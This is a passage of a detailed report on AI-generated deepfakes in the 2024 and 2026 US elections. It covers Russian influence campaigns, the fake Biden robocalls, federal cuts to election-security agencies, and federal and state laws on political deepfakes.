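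Storm-1516 made several other fakes that autumn. In one, a woman accused Harris of injuring her in a 2011 hit-and-run. In another, someone tore up ballots marked for Trump in Bucks County, Pennsylvania. Klepper (2024), in *Foreign election meddling extends to Congressional races*, reported that intelligence officials had warned that Russia, China and Cuba had all launched operations around House and Senate contests as well.

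### The wrong footnote

On October 22, 2024, an official from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) told reporters that Russian actors had created and spread the false claims about Walz's earlier career. Warner's footnote instead cites a November 1 joint statement by ODNI, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA, which does not blame Russia for those claims.

In that statement, the three agencies attributed two other videos to Russia. In one, a man posing as a Haitian immigrant said he had voted illegally in several Georgia counties. The other accused someone connected with the Democratic presidential ticket of taking a bribe from an entertainer. The agencies did not name that person. A reader could assume it was Walz, but the fake student accused him of something other than bribery.

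The slip barely weakens Warner's argument, because the attribution exists elsewhere. The November statement better illustrates how fast the agencies worked in 2024. They blamed Russia for the Georgia video about a day after it began to circulate, and they had done the same a week earlier with the Bucks County ballot video.

### The New Hampshire robocalls

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters in the state got a phone call in what sounded like Biden's voice. The recording included a phrase he often uses, "What a bunch of malarkey", and told Democrats to save their votes for November, wrongly implying that they couldn't vote in both elections. The caller ID showed the number of Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state's Democratic Party who was supporting a write-in campaign for Biden.

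Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had ordered the calls. He had been working for Dean Phillips, a congressman running against Biden, but Phillips's campaign denied knowing about the calls and Kramer said he had acted alone. Kramer paid Paul Carpenter, a magician from New Orleans, $150 to make the recording. Carpenter told NBC News that he used software from ElevenLabs, and that the job took less than 20 minutes and cost him $1. New Hampshire's attorney general estimated that 5,000 to 25,000 calls went out.

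The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024 under its rules against faking caller ID. The fine was for using Sullivan's phone number, not for imitating Biden's voice. Lingo Telecom, the phone company that carried the calls, paid $1 million to settle its own case.

New Hampshire also prosecuted Kramer, but in June 2025 a jury acquitted him of all 22 charges, half for felony voter suppression and half for impersonating a candidate. The defense argued that the primary was not a real election because the Democratic National Committee had refused to recognize it, and that Biden was not a candidate because his name was not on the ballot. Kramer testified that he wanted to alert the country to the dangers of AI. He told the Associated Press that he would not pay the FCC's fine.

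Only some of the measures in the 2026 letters would have helped against these calls. Warner's ten requests to distributors would not have affected them, because voters received the calls by phone and he wrote to no telephone company. His requests to vendors are much more relevant. ElevenLabs was among the recipients, and a vendor looking for impersonation would have good reason to check for the president's voice first.

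### Did the two incidents "largely fail"?

Warner offered no evidence for his statement that these acts had mostly failed to affect the elections, but the primary result supports him on the robocalls. Biden won on write-in votes alone, with about 64 percent to Phillips's 20. The calls could only have lowered Biden's total, so they did not change who won. They may still have kept some people at home, and nobody seems to have counted how many.

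The Walz video is harder to judge because Harris and Walz lost. US intelligence officials have long said that Russia favored Trump, but his win isn't evidence that the video helped. Trump won all seven of the main swing states, and a smear that reputable news outlets had debunked within days is unlikely to have moved that many votes. But the video's 5 million views don't show how many people believed it. No study isolated its effect from everything else that happened in those three weeks, so "no sign that it worked" would have been more accurate than "largely failed".

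### The celebrity clips

Members of Congress had some warning that Russia would try again. In a July 20, 2026 letter, eight Democrats and one Republican asked CISA and the attorney general to study recent elections in Moldova and Armenia (Office of Representative Ross, 2026). Russia had used AI, fake news sites and, in Moldova, deepfakes to try to defeat the pro-European governments of both countries. Both governments stayed in power, and the nine members noted that Russia had apparently failed.

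The first widely reported fakes aimed at the midterms came in September. According to The Insider's *Russia's Matryoshka bots impersonate celebrities in new campaign targeting U.S. midterms* (2026), at least eight posts with two videos each appeared on X on September 11 and 12. The videos carried CNN's logo and showed actors such as Julia Roberts, Sarah Jessica Parker and Christopher Lloyd. In most of them, the actor had supposedly learned something so disturbing about the Democrats that he or she could no longer vote for them. The accusations included corruption, child abuse and support for "the Zelensky regime", a Russian propaganda term for Ukraine's government. Each video ended with a request to share it.

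Antibot4Navalny, a group of volunteers who track Russian bots, had spotted the clips and tied the accounts to a network it calls Matryoshka, after the Russian nesting doll. Other researchers call the network Operation Overload, because it tries to swamp journalists with fakes to check. Graphika, a company that analyzes online networks, reached a similar conclusion on September 21 in *Russia-Aligned Influence Operation Targets US Midterm Candidates, German State Elections*. It had "high confidence" that both Overload and the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which the late Wagner mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin set up, were involved. It based this judgment on the style of the posts and how the accounts spread them. The same accounts had attacked nine Democratic politicians by name, including Talarico, Sherrod Brown in Ohio, Roy Cooper in North Carolina and Senator Jon Ossoff in Georgia.

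The operation also made fake videos about its own fakes. Graphika found a clip styled as a CNN report about the actors supposedly suing over the unauthorized use of their likenesses. Other videos put BBC and Politico logos on invented quotes from Brandy Zadrozny, a journalist who had exposed the campaign, to suggest that Democrats were blaming Russia for their own tricks.

#### Were they deepfakes?

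Most news reports called them that, but researchers disagree about how the operation altered the celebrity videos. Graphika wrote that the videos used authentic footage with text laid over it, and did not mention altered sound. On that description, they are manipulated media but not deepfakes, and could have been made with a free video editor. Shalev (2026) wrote in a newsletter article, *Russian Operatives Clone Sarah Jessica Parker to Stop Democrats Voting*, that the operatives had cloned the actors' voices and added new audio to real footage. Bloomberg called the videos "AI-fabricated", as quoted in Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026).

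The two accounts could describe different clips, or Graphika may have left the audio out of its account. Cloned voices are plausible because Overload has used AI-generated speech before. The difference matters for Warner's measures because watermarks and classifiers for AI media don't help when a genuine interview has a false caption.

#### How many people saw them?

Probably far fewer people saw the posts than the view counts suggest, because Bloomberg found that the operators were using bots to inflate the numbers. Meduza's summary of that reporting, *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026), describes posts that reached as many as 200,000 views in their first hour and then stopped gaining views, with almost no likes or reposts, which is not how real audiences behave. A high count may make a post look popular to the few people who see it, and may also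 impress whoever is paying for the campaign.

X had suspended many of the accounts by the time Graphika wrote about them on September 21, but the operation continued. By mid-October, Bloomberg had counted scores of other clips with false allegations against Democratic candidates. Because new accounts are easy to create, suspending old ones makes this sort of campaign harder to run but doesn't stop it.

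### The Talarico and Brown videos

Storm-1516's contribution was smaller but seems to have reached more real people. On October 20, the day after early voting opened in Texas, an X account posted two videos in which a man claiming to be a former student of Talarico, who used to teach at a middle school in San Antonio, accused Talarico of sexually assaulting him. The accusation was invented, and the operation had used the same story of a teacher assaulting a student against Walz two years earlier.

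NPR reported how the videos spread:

1. The account that posted them was about a month old and had few followers. Its profile gave a US location, but X had flagged that it might be hiding its real one.
2. A network of 15 accounts, which Linvill identified as bots, shared the post at once.
3. About 12 hours later, three accounts with large followings put one of the videos in posts of their own. All three had spread Storm-1516's stories before, and one had advertised for paid partnerships.
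4. Other accounts pasted those posts into replies to politicians and journalists.

One of the videos had roughly 857,000 views after 24 hours, according to Alethea, a company that tracks online threats. Meduza noted that NBC News later found more than 1.3 million views on a single post. Bots may have inflated these figures too, but more of the views are likely to be real because the large accounts had followers, which the celebrity clips mostly lacked.

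By late on October 21, X had suspended the original account and one of the three large ones, and the other two large accounts had taken their posts down. That is quick for content moderation, but most of the spread had already happened. *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by MPR News, reports that copies were still online a week after the videos appeared, some with hundreds of shares.

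The attribution is fairly solid. Linvill found that accounts sharing the new videos had also shared earlier Storm-1516 material, and Graphika judged that the videos were very likely deepfakes. YAC News' *Russian operation's deepfake accused Talarico of assaulting a pupil* (2026), from an anonymously run activist site, adds that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, also attributed the videos to Storm-1516. It also quotes the real former student, who told the fact-checking site Lead Stories, "I've looked at it, and it's not me." None of the researchers had access to the operation, so they inferred its role from habits and shared accounts. Someone else could imitate those habits, but would have had trouble using the same network of influencers.

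A second video attacked Brown. It looked like a newscast and used photographs of his former staff. Haya Akbik, who had interned for him, told the Associated Press that the claims it attributed to her were "completely made up". Hany Farid, the forensics specialist who had missed the label on the NRSC's Talarico ad, analyzed both fakes. He thought AI had probably generated the Talarico video, but called the Brown video a "fairly low-tech fake" that likely involved some AI manipulation.

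The incidents also harmed private people. Storm-1516 used the names or faces of a former pupil and a former intern, and a reporting tool reserved for public figures would not have covered either of them.

### What Warner and Himes said

Warner and Himes spoke to reporters on October 21, the day after the Talarico videos appeared. They had just received a classified intelligence assessment of foreign efforts to influence the election. Warner said that Russia was "going after Democrats", as it had in earlier elections, and Himes said that it was trying to create "a sense of chaos and anarchy".

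Some coverage suggests that Warner and Himes, or the intelligence agencies, specifically blamed Russia for the celebrity clips. Meduza's headline attributes that finding to US intelligence, but the article attributes it to researchers. In *Lawmakers say US briefing showed Russia targeting Democrats with misinformation*, a Reuters report on KSL, neither man mentions celebrities, and Himes says he can't describe the Russian material because it is classified. Warner mentioned fake AI ads about Talarico and Ossoff, but he drew those examples from news reports. His remark is also ambiguous, because Republicans had made AI ads about Talarico too.

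The two men were also slightly unclear about whom Russia opposed. Warner spoke of Democrats, but NPR reported that, according to the two men, the assessment showed Russia opposing candidates of either party who had backed Ukraine. Both descriptions could be true if most of those candidates are Democrats, or if Russia works harder against the Democratic ones. Every American politician Graphika listed as a target in September was a Democrat.

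Himes and Warner belong to the party that the campaign was attacking, and no outsider can compare their summary with the report. ODNI and the White House did not immediately respond to Reuters. CISA, which had helped to publicly identify Russian videos in 2024, didn't answer the Associated Press either. The administration had cut back federal work on foreign influence by then, which may explain some of the silence. So publicly attributing particular videos fell largely to companies like Graphika and Alethea, and to a university lab in South Carolina. They agreed with the two lawmakers' main point that Russia was attacking Democratic candidates online.

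Both lawmakers distinguished influence from interference. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Interested Parties Memo on Election Security July 15 2026* (2026) explains that influence covers things like disinformation and leaks of hacked material, while interference means tampering with ballots, vote counts or voter registration. Himes saw plenty of influence but neither the ability nor the intention to interfere. He and Warner worried that Trump would blur the two to contest the results. In July Trump had given a televised address about foreign threats to voting systems, without evidence that anyone had disrupted an election, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?*.

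### Other countries

There is much less evidence about other governments. Matishak (2026) reported in *Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms* that, according to Himes, the classified assessment also found targeted influence efforts by China, and efforts by Iran and North Korea. Himes was more cautious about China in a Reuters report, which quoted him as seeing "no reason to believe" that it had stopped what it did in the past. The Chinese Embassy called his comment a smear.

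Himes gave no example of a Chinese, Iranian or North Korean deepfake, and neither Matishak nor Reuters described one. The Council on Foreign Relations also listed China and Iran alongside Russia as countries running secret influence campaigns, but such campaigns can use fake accounts that post only text. On the public evidence, the foreign deepfake problem in the 2026 midterms was mostly Russian.

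### After the vote

Democrats won both chambers, so the Russian campaigns did not save the Republican majorities, but the overall result doesn't show whether the campaigns took votes from any single candidate. Lisa Kaplan, Alethea's founder, told NPR that fakes released so late are meant less to change people's views than to affect who turns out by stirring up anger or fear. If she is right, researchers would have to look for the effect among people who stayed home, as they would have with the New Hampshire robocalls.

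The intelligence agencies may publish their own account, but it could take a long time. They finished their assessment of foreign threats to the 2022 midterms in December 2022 but did not release a declassified version until December 2023, 13 months after the election.

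## What was the pullback in federal resources?

Most of the "abrupt pullback" Warner complained about in March 2026 had happened between February and August 2025. In those months the Trump administration disbanded the FBI team that tracked foreign influence, broke up an intelligence center that did similar work, and stopped funding a service that passed threat warnings to local election offices. It also began shrinking CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, which lost about a third of its staff. CISA offered the states more help from August 2026, but many states had made other plans by then. Seven of Warner's 16 measures overlap with the agencies' old work, though none fully replaces it.

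### How the agencies worked in 2024

Detecting foreign influence operations was mostly the job of the intelligence agencies. The National Security Agency (NSA) and others collected information abroad, and the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which opened in 2022 within the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), combined it. An official called the election threats executive convened experts from the agencies to judge the evidence. The FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, set up in 2017, investigated foreign operations aimed at Americans.

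ODNI, the FBI and CISA then alerted the public. ODNI's regular briefings included alerts about deepfakes of Kamala Harris, according to The Record's *ODNI taps officials to coordinate response to foreign election threats*. The government had done little to alert the public in 2016. Jen Easterly, CISA's director in 2024, called the 2016 Russian campaign a "wake-up call" in PBS's *U.S. cybersecurity officials warn of foreign efforts to sow doubt and chaos*.

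The FBI was the main agency that warned social media companies about accounts it believed foreign governments were running. The companies decided what to do with these leads. CISA's role in 2018 and 2020 was more contentious. When state and local officials reported posts as false information about voting, CISA forwarded them to the platforms. It stopped doing this before the 2022 midterms.

CISA also gave election officials free security checks and training, had an election adviser in each of its 10 regions, and funded the Elections Infrastructure Information Sharing and Analysis Center (EI-ISAC), through which election offices learn about threats. On Election Day 2024 it ran a war room for state and local officials and updated reporters every few hours, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026). CBS News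 reported that CISA and the FBI also helped states deal with bomb threats and envelopes of white powder.

Much of CISA's election work had little to do with deepfakes. The agency did prepare for them, as its adviser Cait Conley discussed in *How CISA Is Working to Protect the Election* (Jurecic, Lostri and colleagues, 2024), but a county clerk was more likely to call CISA about a suspicious email than about a deepfake.

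### What the administration cut

Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force on February 5, 2025, her first day as attorney general. The FBI can still investigate foreign influence operations, but it no longer has a team whose main job is to find them and warn the platforms.

That same month, CISA put its 10 regional election advisers and the staff who worked on foreign disinformation on leave, according to Michigan Public's *Efforts to fight foreign influence and protect elections in question under Trump* (2025). By the state and local elections of November 2025, it had also given up its Election Day situation room, as Paul Lux, the chair of EI-ISAC, confirmed to O'Neill in *U.S. elections face security test as DHS cuts local cyber support*.

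Reports put CISA's losses at roughly 1,000 people, which they describe as anything from "nearly one-third" to "more than one-third" of its workforce. Warner wrote that the administration had fired them, while CBS News' *Trump zeroes in on election security* (2026) included people who had left. The figure covers the whole agency, which also protects water systems and power plants, so it is a poor measure of lost election help.

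In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, scaled back the Foreign Malign Influence Center and moved many of its duties to two other ODNI offices. So the work continued in some form, but for months outsiders couldn't tell who was in charge. In May 2026, Route Fifty's *Feds assign two officials to lead intelligence coordination on election threats* (2026) reported that Dave Mastro and James Cangialosi had been named joint election threats executives. Both already had other senior jobs. That year's public assessment of worldwide threats did not describe any foreign threat to US elections, which Route Fifty called the first such omission in nearly a decade.

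In March 2025, CISA cut off federal money for EI-ISAC, which shares election security information with the states. The center stayed open by charging for membership, which excluded offices that could not or would not pay. Congress tried to reverse the cut on April 30, 2026, when it told CISA to continue its election program, including EI-ISAC and the regional advisers, and appropriated more than $39.6 million, apparently for the program as a whole. By September 2, EI-ISAC had received none of that money, according to a letter from Senator Alex Padilla's office (2026).

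The administration's budget proposal for 2027 would end CISA's election program. It would also cut another $700 million from the agency, which could mean 900 more layoffs, according to *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections* (Clark and Mannix, 2026).

### The administration's reasons

The main reason given was censorship. In an order signed on his first day back in office, Trump accused the Biden administration of suppressing Americans' speech under the guise of fighting misinformation. Republicans had made the same complaint about CISA's contacts with platforms, as Votebeat (2025) described. ODNI argued that the old influence center raised constitutional concerns because it coordinated with social media companies.

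Officials gave other reasons for the pullback. Bondi said she wanted to free up resources for more pressing priorities and prevent "weaponization" of the FBI's work. CISA's public affairs director, Marci McCarthy, told Karnowski and Smyth that the agency was "laser-focused on securing America's critical infrastructure". Another CISA official said its experts would still give election guidance if asked. The White House disputes that it weakened anything, and said in October 2026 that Trump had done more than any other president for free and fair elections.

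The censorship complaint has some merit when applied to CISA's former practice of forwarding posts, because a company may find it hard to ignore even a polite request from a government that regulates it. But the courts never settled whether the agencies had broken the law. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court overturned an order limiting such contacts because the plaintiffs had not shown that federal pressure caused the platforms to restrict their posts.

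The complaint is a much weaker reason for the rest of the cuts. CISA had stopped forwarding posts about three years earlier. Telling voters that a video is Russian doesn't take it down, and checking a county's computers for security holes doesn't involve anyone's speech.

Many election officials made a similar case. Kathy Boockvar, a Democrat who ran Pennsylvania's 2020 election, told Votebeat that CISA's help was "one of the great successes" of the first Trump administration. Adrian Fontes, Arizona's Democratic secretary of state, compared the cuts to closing the national weather and ocean agency before hurricane season. In February 2025 the leaders of the national association of secretaries of state asked Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, to keep CISA's core election services. She replied that the department was reviewing them, but nine months later the secretaries were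 still waiting to hear its plans, according to OPB's *Big changes to the agency charged with securing elections* (2025).

Denny Hoskins, Missouri's Republican secretary of state, said he had "the utmost confidence" in the administration, according to NOTUS's *States Are Struggling to Replace the Election Cybersecurity Infrastructure Trump Dismantled*. He seems to have been in the minority, at least judging by local officials. In the Brennan Center's 2026 survey, broad majorities of local officials wanted the federal government to provide the kinds of services it had cut.

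### What members of Congress asked the agencies

Warner pressed the agencies harder than he had pressed the companies. On May 6 he sent the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which oversees CISA, nine questions about its election work and asked for answers by May 15. In the letter, which appears in his office's *Ahead of Midterm Elections, Warner Presses DHS* (2026), he asked how many people still worked only on elections and why CISA had not released the review of its election work that it finished in March 2025.

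On June 10 Warner wrote again, with two other Democrats, Padilla of the Senate Rules Committee and Gary Peters of the Homeland Security Committee. They addressed the heads of ODNI, DHS, the Justice Department, the FBI and the NSA. In the letter, which Warner's office published in *Warner, Padilla, Peters Demand Answers on Election Security Preparations* (2026), the senators called ODNI's preparations "clearly still in their infancy". They wanted regular staff briefings through November and a briefing for all senators by June 25.

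The senators had some reason to complain. Mastro and Cangialosi had briefed some Senate aides on May 8, but the FBI and CISA had not granted requests to give their own briefings. The senators also said they had received no intelligence reports on election threats. ODNI's spokesperson had said in May that its briefings were "on par with" those of earlier election years. The two accounts can both be true if ODNI was counting meetings rather than the written reports the senators said they lacked.

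In July, Representatives Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wrote to CISA, DHS, the Justice Department and the Federal Election Commission. They asked the agencies to work together so that AI would not keep voters from getting accurate, neutral information. *Lawler, Gottheimer Urge Federal Agencies to Coordinate Against AI Threats* (2026), a summary from Lawler's office, suggests they were at least as concerned about what chatbots tell voters as about deepfakes. The summary doesn't mention the cuts, which may be why a Republican was willing to sign the letter.

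It is unclear whether any agency answered these letters in writing. The best evidence of what Congress received comes from October, when Himes, Warner's counterpart in the House, said that Jay Clayton, Gabbard's successor, had provided a required classified summary after taking office. But Himes said Congress had not received the reports the law requires 120, 60 and 30 days before an election, according to NPR's *Top 2 Democrats on Intel say they're preparing for Trump to claim* (2026). The classified assessment that he and Warner discussed with reporters did not arrive until October 20, two weeks before the vote. ODNI did not immediately respond to NPR.

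### What remained by November

CISA resumed only some of its election work, and did so late. On August 10, 85 days before the election, its acting director, Nick Andersen, joined a call with state election officials. Landers and Adams reported in *State voting officials join CISA security call with election 85 days away* that CISA promised physical and cybersecurity assessments to any state that asked, but did not commit to practice exercises, test hacks or intelligence briefings. One official compared the call to "security theater".

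Trust was as big a problem as money. Markwayne Mullin, Noem's replacement at DHS, had recently threatened to prosecute election officials who did not cooperate with the administration. Someone on the call asked why they should work with an agency whose boss wanted to jail them. ProPublica found that Trump had placed roughly two dozen people in jobs that could affect elections, 10 of whom had worked to reverse the 2020 result. A state that feared how DHS might use its data had good reason to refuse even free help. Arizona still planned to accept the help on Election Day, according to *Renewed CISA support comes too late for midterm prep* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

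By November the intelligence agencies were still collecting information and sending some of it to Congress. CISA still offered assessments, and EI-ISAC still served its paying members. But the channels for passing information from the agencies to everyone else were mostly gone. In mid-October, *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cited sources who described weakening federal cooperation with states and industry. The day before the vote, The New York Times reported that CISA would be "largely absent" on Election Day.

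Analysts had received no reports of a foreign influence operation by 9:30 p.m. on Election Day, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Election office reports failed attempts to hack its online services*. That is mildly reassuring, but the Russian videos had come out weeks earlier, and the lack of reports means less when fewer people are collecting them.

### Which of Warner's measures would fill a gap?

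The table matches the agencies' work in 2024 with the seven measures that come closest to it.

| Federal work in 2024 | Warner's closest measures | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting foreign operations | Vendors and distributors each look for impersonation campaigns (two measures) | Intelligence collected abroad |
| Warning platforms | Distributors exchange information with one another | Leads from outside the platforms |
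| Telling the public | Distributors keep a public database and work with independent media and civil society; vendors run rapid-response channels (three measures) | Official attribution backed by secret evidence |
| Supporting state and local officials | Distributors help election officials authenticate their posts | Security checks, training and threat alerts |

Information sharing between platforms is probably the best substitute for federal help. The FBI could tell several companies about the same network of accounts, and without those warnings each company may see only the accounts on its own platform. Platforms can share what they find without the government's help, and nobody could call that federal censorship. But a company can't intercept a Russian officer's messages, so it will usually learn about an operation only after the posts appear.

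State and local officials would gain the least. In May 2026, Warner asked how a warning would reach them now that the administration had "decimated" CISA: "where's the distribution model"? He had not addressed that question in his March letters. He asked platforms to help election officials prove that the officials' own posts are real, but not to alert officials to fakes that give voters the wrong polling place.

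The other nine measures, such as attaching content credentials and building classifiers, would be about as useful without the administration's cuts. Warner did not ask for regular public reports on foreign operations that use the companies' tools, which might have helped more. The Brennan Center recommended in 2026 that AI companies publish such reports, including how large the campaigns were and what the companies did about them. OpenAI and Meta had already published some, so Warner could have asked the other 15 companies to do the same.

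## What does US law say about deepfakes in political ads?

No federal statute specifically regulates deepfakes in political ads, and neither of the two agencies that considered a rule in 2024 adopted one. Thirty-one states had laws on political deepfakes by July 2026, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*, though that count includes some laws that courts have blocked. Federal judges have ruled against two laws in California and one in Hawaii. No federal appeals court seems to have decided whether the First Amendment allows a state to ban political deepfakes.

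### Federal agencies

The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, spent more than a year considering the advocacy group Public Citizen's petition for a rule against deepfakes. On September 19, 2024, the commissioners voted 3–1, with two abstentions, not to write one, according to *FEC Issues No New Rulemaking in the use of AI*, a notice from the AAPC, the political consultants' trade association. They then voted 5–1 for an interpretive rule, which explains how the commission reads existing law. The commissioners considered the existing ban on "fraudulent misrepresentation" to be "technology neutral", so it covers AI too, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Campaign Finance Policy*. The FEC (2024) added that its interpretation binds neither the commission nor the public.

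That ban covers only candidates, and people working for them, who pretend to speak for an opponent or another party in a way that damages that opponent or party. The NRSC released the Talarico video under its own name, so the ban almost certainly did not apply. Enforcement was also weak, because from May 2025 the FEC went many months without the four commissioners it needs to open an investigation.

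The FCC, which regulates communications, did more, but mainly about phone calls. On February 8, 2024, 18 days after the fake Biden robocalls, it ruled that an AI-generated voice counts as an "artificial" voice under a 1991 law, so callers generally need a person's consent before using one in a robocall. In July 2024 the FCC also proposed making broadcasters, cable companies and satellite services ask political advertisers whether their ads contained AI-generated content. Stations would have announced the answer on air and kept a public record of it. The proposal did not cover online ads, and it would not have stopped any ad from running. Two Republican commissioners voted against it. One of them, Brendan Carr, became chairman in January 2025, and the FCC has not adopted the rule.

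The Communications Act gives candidates for federal office a right to reasonable access to broadcast airtime, and forbids stations to censor any candidate's ad. A station can't refuse or edit a candidate's ad because it contains a deepfake of an opponent, even if it knows the deepfake is there. Because stations can't censor these ads, the Supreme Court ruled in 1959 that nobody can sue them for libel over what a candidate says.

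These protections apply only to ads from a candidate's own campaign in which the candidate appears. Stations can reject ads from parties and outside groups, and can be sued for libel if they run them. A Texas station could therefore have rejected the NRSC's Talarico video, but probably not a similar one from his opponent's campaign. Social media companies have no such duty to carry candidates' ads.

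### Bills in Congress

The Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove sexual deepfakes when victims ask, but not political ones. Two bipartisan Senate bills would have done the most to address political deepfakes.

The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act would ban the knowing distribution of materially deceptive AI-generated audio, images or video of a federal candidate, if the aim is to influence an election or raise money. The candidate could ask a court to stop the distribution and could sue for damages. The bill exempts satire, parody and news reports that make clear the material may be fake. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced it in 2023 and again in 2025. The ban would apply at any time, so it would have covered an ad released in March.

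The AI Transparency in Elections Act, from Klobuchar and Lisa Murkowski, an Alaska Republican, would require a disclaimer on political ads containing images, sound or video that AI generated or substantially altered. Minor edits such as color correction would not count. The Senate Rules Committee approved both bills in May 2024, but the full Senate did not vote on either.

No federal law of either kind had passed by early December 2026, and every pending bill expires when the new Congress convenes in January. House Democrats plan to try again. Representative Joe Morelle of New York, the top Democrat on the committee that handles federal elections, is in line to chair it after his party's victory. He has his own bill to require disclosure, and he said in Axios' *Democrats eye 2027 crackdown on AI in election ads* (2026) that regulating AI in campaigns would "absolutely" be a priority.

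Morelle's bill would probably need 60 votes in the Senate, as most bills do, and Trump could veto it. Republicans may also see the bill as aimed at them, since Axios found that they had made most of the AI campaign material, although some Democrats had used it too.

### State laws

Only five states had laws on political deepfakes before 2024, and Montana became the 25th in 2025, according to Public Citizen's *25 States Enact Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes*. Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019 Present* counted 28 states with such laws by January 9, 2026, and three more had passed them by July. Both parties have supported the laws in every state that passed one, according to Public Citizen's *Tracker*.

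WashU Law's *Political Media* explains that most states require disclosure rather than banning the ads. Many of the rules apply only near an election. The table shows the main types.

| Type | Example | What it requires | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban near an election | Minnesota | No spreading realistic fakes of people without their consent to hurt a candidate or sway a vote | In force, under challenge |
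| Ban near an election | Texas | No deepfake videos within 30 days of an election, if meant to hurt a candidate or sway the vote | In force |
| Ban with exceptions for labeled media | California AB 2839 | No deceptive fakes likely to harm a candidate or confidence in the result; satire must carry a label | Blocked for three plaintiffs |
| Ban with exceptions for labeled media | Hawaii Act 191 | No reckless distribution of deceptive ads that risk harming a candidate or changing votes, unless labeled | Struck down |
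| Disclosure duty | California AB 2355 | Political committees must say when AI generated or substantially altered an ad | In force |
| Platform duty | California AB 2655 | Large platforms must remove or label fakes that users report | Blocked, on appeal |

The NRSC released its Talarico video nearly eight months before the general election, far outside Texas's 30-day window. The fake accusations against Talarico on October 20 fell within that window, but a Texas prosecutor is unlikely to be able to arrest whoever made them in Russia.

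A campaign that advertises nationally has to follow many different state rules. Matthew Shapanka, a lawyer at Covington, wrote before the vote in *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms* that no consensus was emerging among the states. Ridout and Franz (2026) write in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI-generated political ads* that these differing rules also leave many AI-generated ads with no disclosure.

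### Minnesota's statute, read closely

Minnesota has one of the strictest laws. Colloton (2026), in *Kohls v. Ellison*, quoted most of it in an opinion for the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for seven midwestern and southern states. A prosecutor has to prove five things:

1. **The item is a deep fake.** It must be "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe it" shows someone saying or doing what that person did not. It must also depend substantially on technology, which leaves human impressionists alone.
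2. **The defendant spread it knowingly, or close to it.** The 2023 text covered people who "reasonably should know" that the item was fake. FindLaw, writing about a later case, refers to reckless disregard, which is harder to prove.
3. **The person shown did not consent.**
4. **The defendant meant to injure a candidate or influence the result.**
5. **The timing fits.** The original window was 90 days before an election. A 2024 amendment added the 90 days before a party's nominating convention and the period after absentee voting starts.

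A first offense can bring up to 90 days in jail. Since 2024, a state or local candidate who breaks the law also forfeits the nomination or office. Forfeiture is a severe penalty for one video, and it gives losing candidates a strong motive to press for charges.

The statute has no exception for parody and does not mention labels, so an ad like the Talarico video would be a hard case if someone ran it in Minnesota in October. Its faint label might not stop a reasonable viewer from believing it. But the fake Talarico mostly recited things the real one had written, so the defense could argue that he had "in fact" engaged in that speech. The legislature doesn't seem to have considered deepfakes that recite a person's real words.

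### California's two defeats

The California cases began with a mock campaign ad released on July 26, 2024 by Christopher Kohls, who posts political videos as "Mr Reagan". In the ad, an AI clone of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls labeled it as parody, but Elon Musk shared it on X without mentioning that it was a parody. Governor Gavin Newsom said such a video should be illegal.

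On September 17, Newsom signed AB 2839 and AB 2655. Kohls sued within minutes, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a page on the case by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. The satire site The Babylon Bee, the video platform Rumble and X soon challenged the laws too.

#### AB 2839 and the First Amendment

AB 2839 applied to the people who made or shared fakes. Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California blocked it in *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025). Because the law restricted speech based on its content, he applied strict scrutiny, which requires a state to have a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it.

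California won the first half of that test. Mendez accepted that deepfakes can mislead voters and put elections at risk, and he cited the Biden robocalls as a real example. He ruled against the state on the second half for several reasons:

- The law punished fakes that might hurt a candidate but not fakes that might help one, which is discrimination by viewpoint.
- It required only that harm be "reasonably likely", whereas defamation and fraud laws generally require actual harm.
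- Almost anyone who received a fake could sue, even if it had not harmed them.
- The state had not shown that gentler methods would fail. Mendez mentioned existing defamation and privacy law, fact-checking, public education and X's Community Notes.

He also found the law too vague. When he asked the state's lawyer whether it covered the Harris parody that started the case, the lawyer would not take a position. If the state can't tell whether that video is illegal, an ordinary user is unlikely to be able to.

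The law also failed despite its exception for labeled satire. The label had to be so large that it would often have filled the screen, and Mendez wrote that a compulsory disclaimer "would kill the joke". He refused to treat the label like the disclosures that campaign finance law requires, which courts usually judge more leniently. Courts could apply the same reasoning to other labeling laws. AB 2355 would probably fare better, because the short notice it requires on a committee's paid ads looks more like the "paid for by" line.

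The injunction protects only Kohls, the Babylon Bee and a third plaintiff, Kelly Chang Rickert. In principle, California could still enforce AB 2839 against others, but they could cite the ruling in their defense.

#### AB 2655 and Section 230

AB 2655 applied to platforms with at least a million users in California. X Corp.'s *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026) describes how the law worked. When a user reported a deceptive fake, the platform had 36 hours to respond. If the fake met the law's conditions, the platform had to remove or label it within 72 hours of the report. The removal duty began 120 days before an election. Candidates and officials who disagreed with the platform's decision could take the platform to court.

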